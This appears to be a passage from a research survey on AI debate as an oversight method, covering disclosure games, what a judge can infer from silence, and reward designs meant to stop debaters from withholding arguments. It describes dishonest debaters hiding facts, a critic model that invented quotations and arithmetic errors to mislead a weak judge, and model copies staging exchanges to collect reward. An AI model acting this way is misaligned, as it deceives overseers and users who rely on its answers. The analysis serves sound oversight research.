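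The prosecutor could not use the entry rule until the suspect gave his alibi. The alibi answered one accusation, but by giving it he lost his defence against another.

Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, studies a game in which each player starts with arguments the other doesn't know about. The players take turns adding arguments to a shared pool, and a player who isn't winning at the end of their turn loses the game. Maher describes the privacy of a player's arguments as a strategic advantage and proves that nobody gains by adding an argument they don't need to get ahead on that turn. A player can usually add a withheld argument later if necessary, whereas stating it early may give the opponent a new reply or undermine another argument the player will need.

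But a player sometimes does better by using more arguments than the minimum. In one of Maher's examples, a player has to defeat two arguments and can use either a single argument that attacks both or two arguments that attack one each. The opponent has a reply that defeats the single argument and wins. If the player uses the pair instead, the same reply defeats only one of them, and the other is enough for the player to win.

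Holding an argument back is safe in Maher's game because a player can respond for as long as they have arguments left. If turns are limited, a player may need to answer an objection before the opponent makes it. Neither saying as little as possible nor disclosing everything is a reliable rule, as two cases from Governatori and colleagues show. In the first, a player wins with a short argument but loses by adding a second route to the same conclusion, because that route establishes a fact the opponent needs. In the second, the short argument fails, and the player wins only by disclosing everything, including a fact that blocks the opponent's reply.

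### The difficulty of choosing what to say

If both players know all the arguments, each can work out who should win without playing. When some arguments are private, a player has to look for a set of their own arguments that succeeds against what is already public. Governatori and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time. Checking one set is quick, but a player with 30 private rules of inference has about a billion sets to choose from.

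This search finds only a move that succeeds until the opponent replies. To know exactly what it loses by disclosing an argument, a debater would also have to consider the opponent's replies, its own answers to them, and so on. Maher considers a player who has secretly learned all of the opponent's arguments and wants a plan that wins against every possible response. Finding such a plan is PSPACE-complete.

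These results describe the worst case, and many real disputes may be easier. But in general a trained debater will have to estimate *q* from experience of similar debates. If Alice thinks Bob has a 70% chance of answering her sound argument when it's really 20%, she will withhold it, so she won't see the debates that would have corrected her estimate.

### Charging for each fact revealed

A simpler approach is to count how much an argument gives away. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, Oren, Norman and Preece propose a rule for software agents that argue with each other. An agent picks the least revealing set of arguments that would put it ahead. If no set would, it picks the least revealing one that would give it a draw. The agent measures what a set reveals by counting the additional statements that anyone could derive from the public arguments, or find to be in conflict, once it has spoken.

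In their example, an agent is trying to show that a site contains weapons of mass destruction, and its opponent has suggested that the factory there makes medicine. The agent replies that the site contains chemicals, that these rule out medicine, and that chemicals together with a factory indicate weapons. This reply reveals two new statements and wins. The agent also has photographs, which it could add without losing its lead, but doing so would reveal more. It keeps them private, along with a rule in its own knowledge base that photographs of a factory show there are no such weapons.

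Oren and colleagues recognise that an agent can win this way even when it would have lost if everyone had known all the facts. They suggest that staying silent to protect such a win could amount to lying.

Part of their reason for saving information is that it may matter in later disputes. An intelligence agency, for example, might avoid using evidence in court that would reveal which codes it could break. The cost of disclosure defined above covers only the current debate, so it would be zero for a fact that the present opponent couldn't use. A count of revealed facts also ignores how damaging each one is. Alice's sound and misleading arguments might both reveal two facts, yet one has a disclosure cost of 0.06 and the other 0.24. Oren and colleagues suggest giving each fact its own numerical cost but leave this to future work. Their method searches every subset of an agent's private knowledge,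 so it takes exponential time.

Governatori and colleagues describe an earlier model by Riveret and others that does put costs on arguments. Each player weighs an argument's chance of persuading a judge against its costs and benefits, and the best choice can be to withdraw it.

### Arguments that hurt the side that states them

A debater may also want to hide an argument when nobody will have a chance to answer it. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) study participants who reveal their arguments simultaneously. They can hide arguments but can't invent them. A fixed rule then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this on the rest.

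In one example, each participant wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. A participant with three arguments gets only one accepted if it reveals them all. If it hides a particular one, the other two are accepted, because the hidden argument would have defeated someone else's argument that was protecting them.

*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, instead gives each participant one *focal argument* that it wants accepted, as a debater has. Suppose Alice claims that Alaska is the better holiday. A second person objects that the lodges there close in February, and a third replies that the list of closures is out of date. Alice privately knows that the owners confirmed the closures yesterday. She wins if she keeps this to herself, because revealing it would defeat the argument that protects her claim.

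Rahwan and colleagues prove that full disclosure is always a participant's best choice if none of the participant's arguments can defeat its focal argument, either directly or through a chain of other people's arguments. This condition isn't necessary. If Alice could also show that she had a booking at a lodge that stays open, the objection would fail anyway, and she would lose nothing by confirming the other closures. All three of her arguments would then be accepted, so the example also shows that a similar condition isn't necessary for every set of arguments when participants count their accepted arguments. The earlier paper claimed that it was both sufficient and necessary.

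Because everyone reveals their arguments at once, nobody can respond to what Alice says. She stays silent to avoid the argument's direct effect on the verdict, so the cost of disclosure defined above plays no part. In a debate with two sides, Bob would have every reason to confirm the closures himself if he knew about them.

### When debate favours the truth

Kovařík and Carey ask on which questions the truth can win even though each debater reveals only what suits it. In their model, the right answer is a number between 0 and 1. Each debater first gives its own answer, and then the two take turns revealing one feature of the world, or fact about it, at a time. The judge can check a feature, so the model leaves out lies about features. Each debater's reward is the distance of its opponent's answer from the judge's final belief, minus the distance of its own answer from that belief. If Alice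 answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice receives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and Bob receives −0.2.

If each debater has even one turn too few to reveal every relevant feature alone, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and each debater has nine turns. All ten hold, but the honest debater can show only nine, and the dishonest one never reveals the tenth. If the judge considered each condition very unlikely beforehand, it will still reject the claim.

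Other questions keep the judge undecided or make it change its mind repeatedly. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features have some property, and each feature is equally likely to have it or not, the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.50 until it has seen all the features. If the property is rare, the judge expects each feature it sees with the property to be the last, so it reverses its opinion whenever another appears.

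A dishonest debater can also gain from an argument that the opponent is certain to answer. Kovařík and Carey describe a feature that looks like a fatal problem until someone reveals a second feature that fixes it. The honest debater has to use one or more turns to reveal the fix. An argument with *q* = 1 was never worth stating in the worked example, but it may be when turns are scarce, because answering it uses up a turn that the opponent needed for something else.

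Their model also implies that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the speaking order changes the rewards substantially, so developers can treat such a change as a warning sign. Suppose that under best play the judge would end at 0.30 if one side spoke first and at 0.70 if the other did. Any answer between these values is optimal for the debaters, so at least one optimal answer is wrong by 0.20 or more, whatever the correct answer is.

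Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence. The judge can then add up the strengths of the facts on the log-odds scale. Each debater does best by revealing its strongest facts, whatever the other has said, so the speaking order doesn't matter and a debater loses nothing by disclosing a fact. The result can still be wrong if one side has more evidence left over when the turns run out. But if both debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can calculate the most that either side could still add. For example, if the losing side's latest fact was worth 0.2 and it has three turns left, it can add at most 0.6. The judge can stop early if that wouldn't change the winner.

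Debate can also give a nearly correct answer without revealing everything, provided that most features matter little. Kovařík and Carey consider a case where each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. The first feature can change the answer by at most a half, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. If each debater has 16 turns, the error is at most 1/16.

Both debaters know every feature from the start, so disclosing one can only change which reply will work best on the judge. In the murder case, the prosecutor would already have known the suspect's location and could have revealed it and the entry rule without waiting for his alibi. Kovařík and Carey mention a possible extension to debaters who each see only part of the world, but they prove nothing about it. Their judge also treats each disclosed feature as if it were revealed by chance, so it learns nothing from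 what a debater chooses to leave out.

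## Deciding what the judge should infer from silence

A judge who knows that debaters choose what to reveal can learn something from what they leave out. Since the early 1980s, economists have used *disclosure games* to study how much a listener can learn from such omissions. In these games, an informed speaker tries to sway a listener with evidence that the speaker can withhold but can't fake. A car dealer, for example, can choose which inspection reports to show a buyer but can't alter them.

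### How scepticism can force a speaker to disclose

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and can either prove it or say nothing. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If no seller ever spoke, the buyer would expect a quality of 0.50.
2. Sellers with a quality above 0.50 would then earn more by proving it, so they do.
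3. Silence now comes only from sellers below 0.50, so the buyer expects 0.25 from a silent seller.
4. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.50 now earn more by proving their quality, and the buyer's expectation falls to 0.125.
5. This continues until only a seller with a quality of 0 has no reason to speak.

Economists call this *unravelling* and trace it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* proves it for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

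The salesman can always disclose everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so if the estimate is never too low, it can't be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if they had seen all the data.

A judge may still need a second debater, because assuming the worst about anything a lone consultant leaves out may not draw out all the evidence. That strategy works for Milgrom's buyer, who can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". But a judge who needs help with a question usually can't tell what evidence the consultant has.

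### When silence is innocent

Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a model by Dye from 1985 in which the speaker may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose the seller has proof of the product's quality with probability *p*. A seller with proof shows it only if the quality is above some cut-off *t*, which is also what the buyer expects from a silent seller. Silent sellers without proof have an average quality of 0.50, and those who are hiding something have an average of *t*/2. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

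*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.50 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

and the solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the seller has proof | Seller hides qualities below | Silent sellers who have no proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |

The more likely a speaker is to have evidence, the worse the listener should think of silence. This penalizes a speaker who really has none. When the probability *p* that a seller has proof is 0.9, a seller without proof gets a price of 0.24, although the average quality of products whose sellers truly have none is 0.50.

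In Jiang's own model, a hedge fund manager shows investors the fund's early trading record and can cut as much of the beginning as he likes. However long a record he shows, investors always have some suspicion that he cut a worse period before it. He still sometimes includes early losses that he could have cut. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers with only slightly poor records would do better to show them. A judge therefore shouldn't assume that a debater who volunteers a weakness is being unusually honest.

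Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists this among several obstacles from earlier work. Suppose every seller has proof but must pay 0.1 to show it. A seller at the cut-off quality *t* earns *t* − 0.1 by showing it and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal at *t* = 0.2, so sellers hide any quality below that. In general, if disclosure costs *c*, sellers hide any quality below 2*c*.

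In a debate, the risk of disclosing an argument comes from the opponent's possible replies and differs from one argument to the next. A judge who can't estimate that risk can't tell whether a silent debater is hiding a damaging fact or a good argument that the opponent could easily twist.

### When the listener's choices are coarse

The buyer in the unravelling argument pays slightly more for slightly better quality. If the buyer can only accept or reject, a seller who already expects a sale gains nothing by proving the product is even better. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) notes that good sellers may then not mind if the buyer confuses them with worse ones.

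*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the buyer pays for a product with an add-on if its expected quality is at least 0.75. Suppose this is the only sale that earns the seller a profit. Sellers with quality above 0.50 can then all disclose that fact and nothing more. Their average quality is 0.75, so they all make the sale, whereas under full disclosure only the top quarter of all sellers would. The best sellers have no reason to prove more, and sellers at or below 0.50 can't truthfully make the same claim.

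A debater under a win-or-lose reward is in much the same position as these sellers, because once a vague statement has persuaded the judge, precise evidence earns nothing extra. Rewarding the debater with the probability the judge assigns to their side restores the incentive to give precise evidence, which unravelling requires. Even under a win-or-lose reward, debaters might still disclose everything, because full disclosure is also an equilibrium in the seller example and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

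### What an opponent adds

With two speakers, the judge may not need to interpret silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that one speaker may be enough to bring out all the relevant evidence if the listener is strategically sophisticated and knows what the speaker wants and what evidence is relevant. If the listener lacks this knowledge, even competition between speakers isn't generally enough. But when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for a sophisticated listener.

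The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that at least one speaker wants the truth known, whatever it is. A constant-sum debate meets this condition if both debaters have all the evidence and room to present it. Suppose the full evidence would put Alice at 0.80. Alice gains by presenting all of it if the judge is at 0.60, and Bob gains by doing so if the judge is at 0.90. Even a judge who draws no conclusions from silence would therefore reach 0.80. The judge can stop at the wrong answer only if the debater who would gain from the truth can't show it.

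When debaters may lack evidence, the judge again has to interpret silence, but can now compare two silent parties. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both sides with one who investigates alone. Shin finds that hearing both sides is strictly better, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the two parties. He attributes the advantage to the arbitrator being able to allocate the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

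A case much simpler than Shin's model shows how this can help. Suppose a single document settles a dispute and is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob. Alice finds it 90% of the time and Bob 50% of the time, and each will show it only if it helps them. If neither produces it, the judge should think there is only a 17% chance that it favours Alice, because she would probably have found and shown it if it did. If the judge then decides against her, the decision will be wrong in 5% of all cases. A judge who searched alone and found the document 70% of the time would have to guess in the other 30%, and would be wrong in 15% of all cases.

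If Alice and Bob each found the document 70% of the time, their silence would leave the judge at 50-50 and the advantage would disappear. This is a concern for debaters trained by self-play, because they have the same abilities. But evidence for one answer may still be easier to find than evidence for the other. For example, showing that a program has a bug is often easier than showing that it has none, because a critic can point to the faulty line. So when a capable critic alleges a bug but doesn't show it, the judge should usually count that against the critic.

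### When the judge can hear only a few arguments

Even fully informed opponents may not have time to say everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the best rules in a small example. Five aspects of a question each favour one of two debaters, which makes 32 possible cases. The debater favoured by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know all five, but each can prove only the aspects in their own favour, and the listener has time to hear only two.

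| Rule | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by proving any two aspects | 10 |
| One debater speaks, under the best rule | 4 |
| Both debaters speak simultaneously, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater speaks and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

The best rule for a single speaker divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and the speaker wins by proving two from the same group. Anyone with at least three aspects can do this, so the listener is wrong only in the four cases where the speaker has exactly two aspects, both from the same group. The five mistakes in the simultaneous debate are an average, because the debaters choose partly at random and the listener has an even chance of being wrong in ten of the cases.

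When the second debater can reply, the best rule specifies which aspects count as an answer to which. If the first debater proves aspect 1, the second wins only by proving aspect 2. The winning replies are 3 or 5 to aspect 2, 4 to aspect 3, 2 or 5 to aspect 4, and 1 or 4 to aspect 5. All five aspects are equally important and independent, yet neither 1 nor 3 answers the other. The strength of a reply depends on what it reveals about the replies the debater didn't give.

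Suppose the first debater proves aspect 1 and the second replies with 3. The second would have replied with 2 if it could, so the listener can infer that 2 favours the first debater. The first debater now has two aspects, needs only one of the remaining two, and has a 75% chance of being right. If the second debater replies with 4 instead, then 2 and 3 must both favour the first debater, who is certainly right. If the second debater proves 2 in reply, the first debater's chance falls to 20%.

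People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another. The opponent had cited an expert report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with a report equally favourable to their own channel, on either Wednesday's or Thursday's programmes. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better answer. A debater who skips Wednesday seems to admit that Wednesday's report favours the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments before treating this as established.

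The best rules can be too intricate to use. Glazer and Rubinstein think that people state the rules of real debates in ordinary language, with categories that everyone recognises. In another example, the aspects are five cities, two of them in the Far East. A simple rule might require a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one that is also outside the Far East. The listener then makes seven mistakes. If only one debater speaks and must name two cities that are both in the Far East or both outside it, the listener makes only four, so under simple rules the listener can do worse by hearing a reply.

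The debaters in these games must prove every claim they make. When Glazer and Rubinstein relax this requirement, a rule with no mistakes becomes possible. The first debater claims, without proof, that three aspects favor their side, and the second wins only by proving one of those claims false. The listener checks at most one aspect, and can treat the second debater's silence as proof of all three claims. This works only if the second debater knows every aspect. If they had only an 80% chance of knowing each one, a first debater who made one false claim would win 20% of the time.

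### Whether to fix the rule for silence in advance

Developers write the judge's instructions before any debate begins, so they could tell the judge to treat silence more harshly than the evidence warrants, in the hope that debaters will disclose more. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) compare a listener who commits in advance to a reward for every possible disclosure with one who decides after seeing the evidence. They show that under natural conditions the outcome is the same.

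The seller who has proof half the time illustrates why. Suppose the buyer wants to minimise the squared difference between their estimate and the true quality, and announces in advance an estimate *a* for silent sellers. The average loss is

(1 − *p*)[1/12 + (*a* − 0.50)²] + *pa*³/3

With *p* = 0.5, the loss is 0.167 if the buyer assumes the worst from silence (*a* = 0). Every seller with proof then shows it, but the buyer badly underrates those who have none. The loss is 0.063 if the buyer draws no conclusion from silence (*a* = 0.50). It is lowest, at 0.057, when *a* is 0.41, the estimate the buyer would have reached without committing to a rule. A slightly harsher rule wouldn't help, because the only additional sellers it would get to show proof are those with quality close to *a*, which the buyer was already estimating correctly.

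The conditions matter because the same game can have several equilibria. Jiang notes that a fund manager might never disclose anything if investors took any disclosure as a sign that earlier results were worse. To rule out such equilibria, Hart and colleagues consider *truth-leaning* equilibria, in which the speaker discloses everything whenever no other choice is better, and the listener takes unexpected disclosures at face value. In a debate with one reply, the listener could likewise follow the best rule without committing to it. But that debate has another equilibrium, in which each debater proves the next favourable aspect on the list and the listener makes seven mistakes instead of three.

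Announcing a rule may therefore be useful mainly for telling debaters which kind of play the judge expects. Hart and colleagues' comparison also assumes that the speaker's evidence is fixed. If a debater can find more evidence by reasoning longer, a harsher rule might still be worthwhile because it gives the debater a reason to search.

### Reading a missing challenge

Under the 2020 debate rules, judges should trust claims that both debaters accept and revise their view of an argument to account for any objections its author conceded. Trusting accepted claims makes sense if the opponent would have challenged any false ones.

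The judge's trust in an unchallenged claim should depend on how often the opponent challenges true and false claims. If the opponent challenges a false claim with probability *d* and a true one with probability *f*, silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). The table shows the result for a claim the judge initially thinks is 60% likely to be true.

| Chance of a challenge if the claim is false | Chance of a challenge if it is true | Probability that an unchallenged claim is true |
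|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% |

The judge can rely on an unchallenged claim if the opponent probably knows whether it is true, would gain by challenging it, and has room to do so.

If neither debater knows whether a claim is true, the opponent is no more likely to challenge a false claim than a true one, and the judge learns nothing from silence. This happens at every step of an obfuscated argument and when two copies of one model share a misconception. If both copies have learned the wrong density for ice, they will agree on it in every debate, and the judge will learn only what the model believes.

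Both debaters may also stay silent about a problem that hurts their answers equally, because even a constant-sum reward gives neither of them a reason to raise it. For example, Alice might recommend Alaska and Bob might recommend Bali, both assuming that the user has two weeks off work. If the user has only three days, neither holiday is possible, but Alice would damage her own answer as much as Bob's by saying so. The judge therefore shouldn't treat the two weeks as confirmed just because neither debater disputed them.

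The 2020 rules allow only 250 characters for objections, so an opponent may also have to leave out a sound one. Milgrom analyses a similar limit, where the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. If Bob has ten objections and shows three, with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge should assume each of the other seven is at most 0.7. If all strengths were equally likely beforehand, the judge should expect the seven to average 0.35, which could still affect the verdict.

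Milgrom's result applies when every piece of data takes up the same amount of space. If Bob's strongest objection needs 300 characters and his speech doesn't have room for it, he has to leave it out. And if Alice makes a claim in the last speech of a debate, Bob can't challenge it, so *d* and *f* are both zero and his silence shouldn't change the judge's mind.

### Reading a concession

The more a concession reduces a debater's chance of winning, the more the judge can infer from it. Under the 2020 rules, challenging an objection may make the whole debate depend on it, so a debater may concede an objection even if she believes it is probably wrong. Suppose Alice would still win 70% of the time after conceding a minor objection, but if she challenged it, she would win only if the judge found it unsound. She will concede whenever she thinks the judge is less than 70% likely to find it unsound,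 so the judge can infer only that she gives the objection at least a 30% chance of being upheld. If conceding would cut her chance of winning to 20%, she would concede only if she gave the objection at least an 80% chance of being upheld.

A debater can even win by conceding a point. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another rule that produces no mistakes, in which the first debater may concede an aspect instead of proving one. If aspects 1, 3 and 4 favour the first debater, that debater concedes aspect 2. The second debater can then win only by proving that aspect 1, 3 or 4 favours the second debater, and none of them does. The listener therefore learns about three aspects that neither debater has proved.

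The judge's instructions also affect how often debaters concede. If the judge treats every conceded objection as established, Alice loses more by conceding, so the concessions she does make are better evidence that the objections are right. But she will also challenge more minor objections, and since the debate follows only one challenged objection, she and Bob may spend the rest of it on a point that hardly affects the answer.

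## Building the cost of disclosure into the reward

A debater may withhold a good argument if the opponent's reply could lower its reward. Developers could therefore reward debaters for disclosing arguments, or make up for any reward they lose to the replies. Published experiments with trained debaters don't appear to have tried either. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, reward each debater with its share of the judge's votes, minus a penalty for overlong critiques and rebuttals. A debater that fails to write its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead. None of this depends on which arguments a debater disclosed. Rewards that depend on disclosure are still only proposals. Developers can calculate what behavior these rewards would encourage, but not how trained debaters would respond.

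In the earlier example, Alice's reward is the judge's final probability that she is right. This probability starts at 0.50, rises to 0.70 if she states an argument Bob can't answer, and falls to 0.40 if he answers it. Bob can answer her sound argument 20% of the time and her misleading one 80% of the time. The table shows Alice's expected reward under several reward rules. An empty argument is one that doesn't change the judge's opinion and gives Bob nothing to attack.

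| Reward | Alice says nothing | Empty argument | Sound argument | Misleading argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Cost of disclosure subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Bonus of 0.10 per argument | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Refund of losses to any reply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Penalty of 0.20 for withholding, if auditors find half of all cases | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

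### Leaving the reward as it is

With the unchanged reward, Alice states the sound argument and withholds the misleading one. Her expected rewards of 0.64 and 0.46 already include the cost of disclosure, which is the reward she loses because Bob can use her argument.

A developer who subtracts the cost of disclosure again makes Alice too cautious. She would still state the sound argument, but not one that Bob can answer half the time. That argument is worth 0.55 after its cost of 0.15 is counted, so she should state it. Subtracting the cost again leaves 0.40, so she keeps quiet. She would withhold any argument that Bob could answer more than a third of the time, when the right limit is two thirds.

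The unchanged reward can still discourage debaters from making good arguments if the judge is weak. With a judge who accepts every good reply but also 60% of bad ones, the sound argument is worth 0.496, slightly less than staying silent. A developer might hope to correct this by adjusting the reward.

### Paying for each argument

With a bonus of 0.10 for each argument, Alice states the misleading one, because her expected reward is 0.56 if she states it and 0.50 if she stays silent. Under the unchanged reward, she would have said nothing. Bob refutes the argument four times out of five, but the rest of the time it leaves the judge at 0.70 for a bad reason. Any bonus above 0.04 is enough to make Alice state the misleading argument, and at 0.10 she breaks even on an argument that Bob is certain to refute.

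She can also collect the bonus without arguing. Five empty statements earn her 0.50, as much as she could gain by taking the judge from undecided to certain. A word limit would restrict this padding, but the padding would then take up words she needed for the sound argument.

With the weak judge, a smaller bonus of 0.02 makes the sound argument better than silence for Alice, but it makes an empty argument better still. The sound argument rises from 0.496 to 0.516, and the misleading argument, at 0.444, still isn't worth stating. An empty argument earns 0.52, so if Alice can make only one argument per turn, she will choose the empty one. Because a flat bonus adds the same amount to every argument, a real argument earns more than an empty one only if it was already better than silence without the bonus. If Alice has room for several arguments, she will state the sound one and add empty ones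 too.

Developers could give the bonus only to arguments that survive Bob's reply. If the judge recognises good replies, a bonus of 0.10 would raise the average reward for the misleading argument by only 0.02, to 0.48, so Alice would withhold it. However, empty arguments always survive, so they would always receive the bonus.

The bonus also means that the debaters' rewards no longer add up to a constant. Both debaters can collect it, so both gain from a long debate in which neither risks anything. Subtracting each debater's bonus from the opponent's reward would remove this shared interest, but each debater would still want to pad.

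### Refunding what a reply costs

Suppose developers restore any reward Alice loses to a successful reply. If Bob's answer lowers the judge's confidence from 0.70 to 0.40, they add 0.30 to her reward. She then gets 0.70 from either argument, whatever Bob does, so her reward no longer gives her a reason to prefer the sound one. She would get the same reward if Bob couldn't see her argument, so for her the debate has become a consultancy. Estimating the loss in advance and adding it to her reward would have the same effect, since 0.64 + 0.06 and 0.46 + 0.24 both equal 0.70.

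Refunding just over a sixth of the loss is enough to make the misleading argument worth stating. If the developers refund a third, Alice loses 0.20 instead of 0.30 when Bob replies successfully, so she breaks even on an argument that he can always answer.

The refund also has to come from somewhere. If it comes out of Bob's reward, he gets 0.30 when he lets the argument stand and 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 when he refutes it. He gains nothing by refuting it, and if replying risks a length penalty, he does better to stay silent. The judge then stays at 0.70 because of a misleading argument that Bob could have answered.

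If the developers supply it, Bob still has a reason to refute Alice, because he gets 0.60 if he does and 0.30 if he doesn't. But the two rewards now add up to 1.30. Compared with the 0.50 each would get from an undecided judge, Alice gains 0.20 and Bob gains 0.10 every time she makes a mistake for him to correct, so two copies of one model could learn to stage such exchanges.

### Refunding only what a bad reply costs

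Alice should lose when Bob finds a real flaw in her argument, but not when he invents one and the judge believes him. Restoring her lost reward only in the second case would repair the damage a weak judge does to her incentive to disclose arguments, provided that someone can tell which of Bob's replies were bad. The judge can't, because it has just accepted them. Developers would need a separate reviewer, such as a person with more time, a stronger model or an automatic check.

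The table assumes the judge who accepts every good reply and 60% of bad ones. The reviewer examines each reply the judge accepted, and Alice gets her 0.30 back if the reviewer calls it bad.

| Reviewer | Sound argument | Misleading argument | What Alice discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.424 | Neither |
| Never wrong | 0.64 | 0.46 | Only the sound one |
| Catches half of the bad replies, rejects 10% of the good ones | 0.574 | 0.466 | Only the sound one |
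| Catches half of the bad replies, rejects half of the good ones | 0.598 | 0.562 | Both |

A mediocre reviewer is good enough, as long as it rarely rejects a good reply. If it catches half of the bad replies, it can wrongly reject up to about 24% of the good ones before Alice starts stating the misleading argument. A reviewer that guesses gives her back half as much as the general refund would.

Some bad replies are easy to catch. Kenton and colleagues' critic invented quotations that a program could have checked against what Alice wrote. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to lead their weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The critic made up arithmetic errors and other flaws, the judge believed them, and training didn't correct the behaviour. A calculator would expose an invented arithmetic error, but an objection based on a subtle misreading of the problem would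 need a reviewer who understood the mathematics.

Reviewing every debate may cost too much. Developers could instead review a random tenth of them and multiply the refund by ten, which would keep Alice's average reward the same. But a single refund would then be 3.00, while her ordinary reward never exceeds 1, so a few reviewed debates would dominate what she learned.

In this scheme, the penalty should fall on Bob and go to Alice. If the reviewer is never wrong, a successful bluff leaves Bob with 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, the same as silence, while a good reply still earns him 0.60. If the reviewer catches only half of his bluffs, bluffing earns him more than silence, and developers could remove this advantage by doubling the penalty to 0.60. But with the reviewer who rejects 10% of good replies, the doubled penalty also raises Alice's reward for the misleading argument to 0.508, and she begins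 to state it. To prevent this, Bob's penalty would have to go somewhere other than to Alice, and the two debaters' total reward would then vary.

A simpler option for developers with a good reviewer is to use it to correct the verdict before computing any rewards. Alice then gets 0.70 and Bob 0.30, the same as with the refund, and the user also gets a better answer.

### Penalising what a debater leaves out

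Withholding is hard to notice from results alone. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, debaters can disclose different sets of true claims and still produce the same correct verdict. Developers might therefore audit debates afterwards and penalise a debater for each relevant argument it had but didn't use.

This penalty backfires if it applies to every argument. Suppose auditors find half of all withheld arguments and deduct 0.20 for each one they find. Alice then expects a reward of 0.40 for staying silent and 0.46 for stating the misleading argument, so she states it. This cancels the one useful effect of Bob's replies. To avoid this, the auditors would have to excuse Alice when she left out an argument because it was wrong. They would then need to tell sound arguments from misleading ones, just as the reviewer had to tell good replies from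 bad.

A penalty for hiding facts makes more sense when the facts hurt the debater's own side. Suppose Alice knows one that would lower the judge's probability for her side from 0.50 to 0.30. Hiding it saves her 0.20, or 0.10 on average if Bob has an even chance of revealing it himself. If the auditors find a quarter of hidden facts, the penalty has to exceed 0.40 for her to prefer disclosing it. The penalty can be smaller if Bob is better at finding such facts.

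Auditors will also accuse innocent debaters. Suppose 10% of debaters have withheld something that mattered, and auditors catch 80% of them but wrongly accuse 10% of the rest. Out of 100 debaters, the auditors correctly accuse eight and wrongly accuse nine. False accusations are likely when the evidence comes from a debater's own written reasoning. Alice might write that the road to the lodge is closed, then notice that she has misread the date and drop the point. An auditor who finds the first remark may wrongly conclude that she withheld a fact.

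If Bob receives the fine, the rewards still add up to a constant, but he gains whenever he can make Alice look as though she hid something. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, analyse a closely related situation in court. A plaintiff and a defendant each spend effort searching for evidence, and an arbitrator then decides between them. There is always one suggestive piece of evidence and sometimes a second, conclusive one. A plaintiff who finds both will show only the first if it helps and the second hurts. The arbitrator then gets the case wrong unless the defendant has also found the second piece.

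Cross-examination here tests whether the plaintiff concealed anything. A plaintiff who concealed something is more likely to fail than one who didn't, but either may fail. A plaintiff who fails loses the case, and the model has no separate penalty for concealment. In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, the conclusive piece of evidence exists half the time. The last row of the table follows from their formulas.

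| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% |
| Plaintiff who hid nothing fails the test | – | 44% |
| Plaintiff who hid the second piece fails the test | – | 85% |
| Arbitrator decides wrongly | 23% | 26% |

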